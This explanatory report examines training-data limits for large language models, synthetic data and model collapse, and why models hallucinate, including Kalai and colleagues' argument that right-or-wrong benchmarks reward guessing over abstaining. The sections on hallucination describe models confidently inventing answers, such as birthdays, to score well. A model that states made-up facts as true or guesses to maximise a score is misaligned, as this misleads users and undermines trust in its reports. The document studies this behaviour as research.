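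By late 2026, the disclosed training runs are well short of the limit. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced about 58 trillion in 2026, compared with 45 trillion for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. From there, the same growth rate would reach 400 trillion in 2029. Closed developers may be closer to the limit. Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data because the companies did not report the size of their training sets. The 2022 forecast gave the wrong date, but the range of dates in the revised forecast has only just begun, so it is too early to say whether that forecast is more accurate.

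A much larger dense model could still run out of data. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 216 trillion training tokens for a model with 10 trillion parameters, which is more than the 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web.

New text won't help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) came with 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub, up to September 2025. That is about 1.4% of Motif 3's training set and less than 1% of the training set of every other 2026 model in the table above.

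Data is already scarce for many languages and subjects, which a global total for web text doesn't show. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that filtering one large web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. That is enough for a model with about 7 million parameters by the Chinchilla rule. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as scarce.

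### Training on the same text more than once

The simplest way to get more out of a limited dataset is to train on it for several full passes, called epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much the later epochs help. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

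They summarised the results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant they estimated at about 15. Four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as many unique tokens, so the repeats are nearly as useful as fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as many unique tokens, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as many.

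The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, including some with 44 passes, the loss started rising partway through. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text. In about a quarter of the cases where they could check, a model trained on several passes ended up worse than one trained on a single pass over the same text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in ordinary training runs, and after about ten in runs with 300 tokens per parameter.

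Chai and Xiong also tested whether larger models gain less from repetition. They found that the cost of repeating text depends on a single quantity:

z = (R − 1) × N / U

In this formula, R is the total number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The added loss is nearly proportional to z, so on a fixed collection of text, doubling the model's size roughly doubles the loss that each repetition adds. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the collection grew in step with the model, the best number of passes barely changed.

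This gives some support to the critics' claim about data, since repeating text helps least in the case that worries them, a large model with a fixed supply of text. But the experiments stopped at 2 billion parameters, so the exact numbers are not reliable for a model hundreds of times larger.

Developers already repeat their better data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists Nvidia's collections of code, mathematics and instructions with their token counts multiplied by two to six, within the range where repetition does little harm. Adding other material helps too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests involving only ordinary language.

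### Spending more compute on fixed data

Repeated training eventually fails because the network starts to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. This is called overfitting, and larger networks are more prone to it. Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, looked for ways to prevent it when compute is plentiful but text is scarce, using only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million.

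Their first remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that one-off coincidences in the text affect the model less than recurring patterns. Most developers set it to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much. With that change, loss fell steadily as the models grew, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model performed as well as the standard method would have with 2.09 times the data.

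The second remedy was to train several models, called an ensemble, separately on the same text from different random starting parameters and average their predictions. Each model seems to pick up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one model's predictions. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models performed as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times the data. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 5.17 times, which is extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size.

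Running five or eight models for every answer would take a lot of computing power, but a developer can train one small model on text that the ensemble generates. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained this way, kept 83% of the advantage of an ensemble of eight models of the same size. In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion.

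Chai and Xiong's experiments seem to contradict this. For 500 million unique tokens, they predicted the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, after which further compute made the model worse. But they used one training recipe and didn't retune the weight decay for larger models. This limit is probably specific to that recipe, and Kim's group shows that a better recipe can shift it considerably.

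It is less clear whether these gains hold at full scale. Kim and colleagues tested their main method on at most 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used about 28,000 times as many. They project that the advantage will hold steady as the data grows, but they describe the fits as noisy. If the method scales, a developer short of text could make up for it with more parameters, which is the reverse of the critics' complaint.

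### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write training text. Models already produce plenty of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The difficulty is producing text that a new model can learn something from.

Synthetic text already makes up a large part of some training sets. The Solar Open team found too little good Korean text to train the strong Korean model it wanted, so it generated 4.5 trillion of its 19.7 trillion tokens. Synthetic text reached 64% of the mix in the later phases. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), web and question-answering text accounts for about a quarter of the pre-training data by file size. Most of the rest is mathematical solutions, code tasks, planning exercises, games and rewritten text. Synthetic data can substantially improve a model's performance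 in a narrow field. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that when Nvidia's researchers added synthetic legal datasets to the training of a smaller model, the model's average on a set of legal tests rose from 64.6 to 74.7.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, takes this furthest by training models only on synthetic text. The team began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources. It used a leading language model to write example questions, reasoning and answers, then trained two smaller models to imitate these examples. One wrote questions about each passage, varying the difficulty, style and language. The other received the question, the passage and a related passage, and wrote out reasoning and an answer. This turned roughly 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of training text.

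The resulting 600-million-parameter model scored 4.7 points below Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones. The comparison models had trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens. To check that the data was responsible, the team trained two identical networks, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational documents, and gave both some extra question-answering training. The model trained on synthetic data still scored 11 to 17 points higher. It fell well behind on tests of broad web knowledge, as expected of a model built from 58,698 articles.

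Training one model on another's output, called distillation, makes the new model's data needs look smaller than they are. The leading model that generated the first examples had presumably needed trillions of tokens, and the smaller models that generated the corpus began as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. A laboratory trying to build the world's best model has no better model to copy from, although Kim and colleagues found that a 300-million-parameter model trained on the output of another model of the same size could outperform that model.

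### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is that errors and omissions build up when models train on other models' output. In the best-known demonstration, published in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, the models gradually lose information about the original human text. Their output becomes more uniform and less realistic. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes most of the damage to this loss of information.

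When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If a developer generates 10,000 documents with the model to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the successor cannot learn about it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

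Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depends on discarding the human text. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. The example above suggests why. If each of nine rounds adds as much synthetic text as there was human text, the human text falls to a tenth of the collection, but every original document about the disease is still in it.

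Even when synthetic text doesn't cause collapse, it can be worse for training than human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which a model trained on the accumulated mixture did worse than one trained on human text alone, because the synthetic share had grown too large. The safest reading is that synthetic text does little harm when developers control how much they add and tie it to real sources.

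Developers have less control over what other people publish. The web pages they collect now include some written by language models, often without a label. DeepSeek's team removed mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to lower the risk of model collapse, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. No filter will catch everything. But new synthetic pages add to the old human text rather than replace it, so the web resembles Gerstgrasser's experiment more than Shumailov's.

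### Checkable tasks and the price of other data

Reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training, needs even less written material. Training makes the model's successful attempts more likely, so someone has to supply the tasks and a scoring program, but not written solutions. Villalobos and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned by playing against itself, as an early success. They were less sure about tasks where a program can't easily check the answer, including most writing tasks.

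The companies that publish their methods now use this technique heavily. *Kimi K2* describes training a model in both real and simulated environments, where it can act and see the results. *GLM-5* describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, multi-step tasks and general ability. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of several fields, then combined them into one by distillation.

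Repetition, weight decay and ensembles reduce the need for text by getting more out of the same words, and they need only extra compute. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning mostly replace web pages with other things a developer has to build or buy: a strong model to learn from, good source material, or thousands of tasks with reliable scoring. Licensed text is another such replacement. DeepSeek lists data obtained through third parties alongside public web pages, and *It's All Training* notes that some website owners now block the programs that collect training text.

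Human labour can fill gaps in the training data, but it can't replace the web. The Solar Open team selected 0.4 trillion tokens of specialised financial, legal and medical text by hand. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Private messages and social media posts might hold another two quadrillion tokens, but using them would be a grave violation of privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

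Facts are the hardest kind of training data to replace with model-generated text. A program can check a proof or run code without being given the answer, but it can't check a minor politician's birthplace unless someone has already recorded it. A model can reword that record in many ways, which may help another model learn it, but people have to supply the original record.

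## Why do language models state falsehoods, and can size remove the cause?

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training produces a base model that is bound to make such errors, and that the usual way of grading models then gives developers little reason to train the guessing out. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, with a new experiment, in April 2026.

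### Why a base model errs even on perfect training text

Language models state some falsehoods because their training text contains them, such as common misconceptions. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would still produce false statements even if every statement in its training text were true.

The proof replaces the task of writing with the easier task of judging. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random. For each item, the model has to decide whether it is valid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the rule is to accept an item when its probability is above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of items that the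 model gets wrong. The theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements it rates above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

Suppose the only statements are the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 500 of the birthdays and has no information about the rest, so it spreads its probability for each of those people evenly over 365 dates. Half the birthdays it writes are right and nearly all the others are wrong, so its error rate is 49.9%. On the test, it accepts the 500 true statements it has learned. It gives each of the other 500 a probability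 of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, and so rejects them. These are half of the true items, so it misclassifies a quarter of the test. Twice a quarter is 50%, δ is zero, and |V|/|E| is 0.3%, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 49.7%.

The factor of two arises because true statements make up all of the training text but only half of the test. The rest of the proof concerns the probability that the model should have given to the true statements it rejects. A calibrated model gives that probability to other statements below the threshold, almost all of which are false.

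The guarantee requires false answers to far outnumber true ones, as they do with dates. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the formula gives no guarantee, although a separate theorem covers multiple choice. The guarantee also requires δ to be small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training makes it small, because if a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling them would lower its average penalty, and training is designed to find such improvements. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 fit this argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning weakened the match.

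If the model in the example replies "I don't know" about the 500 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, it makes no errors. The theorem still holds, because real text gives those people's birthdays and the model never does, which raises δ to 50% and lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to zero. So a model that never hallucinates has to imitate its training text poorly, but that doesn't matter in a product people use to find information. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every other question, so hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

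Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a model from stating falsehoods. A base model would learn how often people give that reply to a given question, which has little to do with whether the model itself can answer correctly.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proposed a way to estimate how often a base model should be wrong about birthdays, and the later paper extends it to questions and abstentions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model that always answers should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

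This argument is about facts that models have never seen, not about models forgetting facts they have seen only once. It uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next catch is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of birthdays mentioned only once in the text indicates how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing from it. The model can only guess those birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a date.

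The full theorem subtracts several corrections from that 20%, and they matter for small datasets:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of facts that appear only once divided by N, the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum is below 8%, and with 10,000 there is no guaranteed minimum. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Users who asked mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and few capitals appear only once in the training text.

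Missing facts don't explain every error. Authors, libraries and journals repeat the titles of published articles many times, yet invented references have been a well-known kind of hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model may be at fault here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their simplest example of a poor model is the trigram, a design common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. Because "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", a trigram has to complete them in the same way. If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

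Current models have similar weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts letters reliably because it spells the word out first. A better model can remove errors like these, but no model of any size can work out a birthday missing from its training text.

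### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks discourage abstaining, because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) if it answers, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, since its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. With a 70% chance, it should abstain, since answering would lose 0.2 points on average. At 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0.

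Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty for wrong answers, so t is zero and any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Web search doesn't change this, because when the search fails, guessing still scores higher on average than not answering.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

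Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earns one point, deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. With a deduction of 3 points, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

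For the *Nature* version, the researchers tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy. Each of four leading models answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and checked whether its two answers agreed. The first answer counted if they did, and otherwise the model abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

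| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by between a third and two thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would leave it out. Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, and the check now raised every model's score. It did so even with no penalty, although in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 because they still answered far too often for those stakes.

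This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it causes models to keep guessing, because the experiment didn't train models under different grading rules and compare them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical limit to the proposed reform. Chatbot users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be, so a model that handles stated penalties well may still misjudge what an ordinary user would prefer.

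None of this depends on the number of parameters. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing in small and large models alike.

### How much a model can store

Size should matter most for facts that are in the training text but that a model hasn't learned. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people to find out how many facts a network can hold. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers chose these details at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information a model had to store to reproduce them.

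They measured this information in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, so a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits. All of a person's attributes together take about 47 bits; the place of work adds none because the employer determines it. After enough training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, so storing one person's attributes, not counting the name, took about 23 parameters. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

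Later estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2025 finding that models like GPT store about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

Small models get many facts wrong despite having so much room for them. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies only when each fact appears about 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of text with nothing useful to learn for every useful token, a model trained with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored only a twentieth as much. With 1,000 exposures, the added text reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3.

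In the same study, marking the useful text with a special token, like a site's name on a web page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned on its own which text was worth storing. A developer whose data rarely mentions a fact can therefore gain a lot by labelling or cleaning that data, without adding parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models kept most of their capacity to store facts. One design with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. Storage capacity therefore seems to depend more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token.

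The invented biographies made these measurements precise, but they are far tidier than web text, where a fact may appear in contradictory versions or only as part of an argument about something else.

### How large a model would need to be to learn rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied real facts by counting the training documents relevant to each question in two standard question sets. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for the training data of several open model families, the largest being BLOOM, with up to 176 billion parameters.

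The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when each had roughly ten relevant documents, and over 55% when each had 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest model, which had 560 million parameters.

Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues tested for this in two ways. On one of the question sets, they found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The documents evidently accounted for much of the model's accuracy on these questions, although the counts of relevant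 documents were rough. When the researchers inspected 300 of the matches, only 60% of the documents contained anything relevant, and a third contained enough to answer the question.

For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a fixed factor. Kandpal and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That is about 5,700 times as many as the largest BLOOM model has and about 600 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has.

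At 2 bits per parameter, a quadrillion parameters could hold more than 100,000 times the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to Wikipedia and textbooks. The obstacle is therefore that models learn too little from a few mentions of a fact, not that they lack room. Making them bigger is a very inefficient way to compensate. The quadrillion figure is also a long extrapolation from models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers now use tens of trillions and repeat their best sources, so a 2026 model should learn many facts that a BLOOM model of the same size missed.

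However, adding more training text helps less than one might expect. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts covered thinly in one collection tend to be covered thinly in others assembled independently, with rank correlations in coverage between 0.87 and 0.97. They thought that letting a model look facts up was more promising than enlarging the model or its training set.

A larger model should therefore make fewer errors about facts that its training text mentions a few times, with each tenfold increase in size bringing a modest gain. Size doesn't help with facts that the text never mentions. This contradicts the critics' claim that size itself produces more falsehoods, but developers still can't remove the cause by scaling alone. There will always be some questions that the model can't answer from what it learned, and whether it then states a falsehood depends on whether it abstains.

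### How a model comes to answer or abstain

A model doesn't obviously need to be large to abstain well. In OpenAI's example of a question in Māori, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

Partial knowledge also seems to lead models to state falsehoods. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its Claude models declined questions about people and things by default, and that recognising a familiar name switched this refusal off. If a scientist's name appears in thousands of documents but her birthday appears in none, the name can switch off the refusal and the model then makes up a date. Larger models could make this mistake more often if they recognise more names, even while they know more about each person, but this is a guess because the finding concerned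 a single model.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that decide between answering and abstaining. They studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, using three question sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a passage that lacks the necessary information.

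Before a model writes its first word, it scores every token it could start with. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". If this margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin in 81% of pairs, averaged across models and question sets. So the models carried information about which questions they couldn't answer. Yet the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, where this information was too weak to stop an answer. That share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

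To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each component of the network and trained the dials to separate the two kinds of question. They then pushed all the dials up in one run and down in another, and kept the components whose dials resisted. This left a median of 5% of each network. The components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while most of those that favour abstaining were in later layers, where the margin was often already high.

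Nguyen and colleagues tested this account by changing the strength of the components. Strengthening those that promote abstention up to threefold reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Strengthening the components that promote answering had the opposite effect, and at ten times their normal strength they nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions. Many wrongful answers remained even when the abstention components were strengthened to 1,000 times their normal level.

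Removing the components that favour answering should have made the models abstain more, but it mainly turned abstentions into answers. The models also became much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these components evidently also help to detect whether a question has an answer.

The researchers then trained a small separate network to read the signals from these components and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 81% of the time, 12 points better than decisions based on the model's own margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The approach also worked on two further question sets and on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, with smaller gains. Much of the information a model needs to abstain well is therefore already inside it, but the model uses that information poorly by default.

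In each of the five families, the larger model's margin separated the questions better. For Gemma, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 72% at 4 billion parameters to 85% at 12 billion. This is a reason not to read too much into OpenAI's Māori example, although the larger and smaller models in a family may differ in more than size. Growth may still not solve the problem, since other studies that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that leading models abstain unreliably. Their own experiments also covered only unanswerable questions. Kalai's birthday has an answer, so the same components may not explain why DeepSeek-V3 made one up.

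### Do errors compound as a model writes?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a long-standing critic of large language models, blames their falsehoods on the fact that they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the answer can never return. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1−e)^n. If e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. On this view, long answers are bound to go wrong, and a larger model only delays the failure by lowering e.

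The arithmetic is right, but it treats errors as independent. Suppose 100 answers of 100 tokens each contain 100 wrong tokens in total, an average error rate of 1%. About 37 answers will be error-free if the errors fall at random, but at least 90 will be if the errors come in clusters of ten. Real errors are likely to cluster because some tokens are much harder to get right than others. In a sentence about someone's birthday, for example, most tokens are easy and nearly all the risk is in the date. Dependence can also lead to more errors. Kalai and colleagues cite research on "snowballing", in which a model makes one false statement and then others that support it.

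The formula also assumes that a model can't repair an error. If each uncorrected error instead has a chance r of being corrected at each token, the chance that the answer is in error at any given point levels off at e/(e+r), however long the answer becomes. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 9%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a single repair rate that holds for all text, but it shows how much LeCun's conclusion depends on r being zero.

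Reasoning models suggest that r is not zero, at least on problems where a model can check its own work. They often write thousands of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, wrote 7,700 for arrowtsx's programming question. For a chain of that length to have even a 50% chance of avoiding a fatal error, e would have to be below 0.009%, so either fatal errors are extremely rare or models recover from many of them. When counting letters, R1 writes far more than V3 and is right more often, which shows the benefit of length directly.

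Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that writing word by word is the root cause of false statements. People also speak one word at a time, and any way of assigning probabilities to whole sentences can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions. Their theorem applies to a base model however it generates text. For example, a model that produced a biography in a single step would still have to guess a birthday that was missing from its training data.

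## What did the first studies of size and reliability find?

Several early studies that compared models of different sizes found that larger models gave more false answers, even though they learn more of the facts in their training text. Critics still rely on these studies. The results were real, but they depended heavily on the choice of questions, how the researchers counted evasive answers, and how developers had trained the models.

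### Common misconceptions in TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The questions cover 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 they tried, with 350 million parameters, answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and that you can't see anything if you smash it. The version with 175 billion parameters answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

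The researchers judged each answer themselves. They counted "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks as truthful. A model that always said "No comment" would therefore have had a perfect score for truthfulness, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative. The table gives their results for GPT-3 and for GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of models trained on different text. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

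| Model | Parameters | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| Human participant | | 94% | 87% | 7% |

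False answers rose from 63% for the smallest GPT-3 to about 80% for the largest, but the largest also gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative. It gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative, like the small model's remark about glass. Among informative answers alone, the share that were true went from about 20% in the smallest model to 19% in the largest for GPT-3, and from 19% to 20% for GPT-Neo/J. Larger models mostly attempted more of the questions, and most of those attempts failed because Lin and colleagues had chosen questions that invite mistakes.

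Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, so evasive answers aren't the whole explanation. In this version, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to true and false answers, so it couldn't be evasive. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to imitation. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck. A model that predicts text better will therefore repeat the superstition more often. Lin and colleagues distinguish these errors from ones that come from learning too little. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A larger model should make fewer mistakes of that kind.

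To test the explanation, the researchers changed one to three words in each question, making it ordinary trivia with the same sentence structure. In every model family, larger models answered these versions more truthfully than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference. So the misconceptions seem to have caused the trouble, rather than odd phrasing.

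The researchers' choice of questions exaggerated the trend a little. They had tried 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently got right, which lowered that model's score. On the other 380 questions, the average truth score (a rating from 0 to 1) still fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest, though the largest did slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter version. GPT-Neo/J showed the same downward trend, even though the researchers had never filtered questions against it.

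The trend soon reversed in models with different training. Anthropic trained a model to behave as if it were always prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences and gave WebGPT a search engine and browser. DeepMind filtered Gopher's training text more heavily. All four did better than the original GPT-3. In the three families that outside groups tested at several sizes (Anthropic's, InstructGPT and Gopher), performance improved with size again among the largest models. Anthropic's model is the best evidence that the training mattered, because without the extra training it showed the same decline as GPT-3.

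Increasing size alone still improved scores very slowly. A straight-line extrapolation suggested that an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, about 60 million times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would score only 48% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 95% for a person. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice, and they had only three data points per model.

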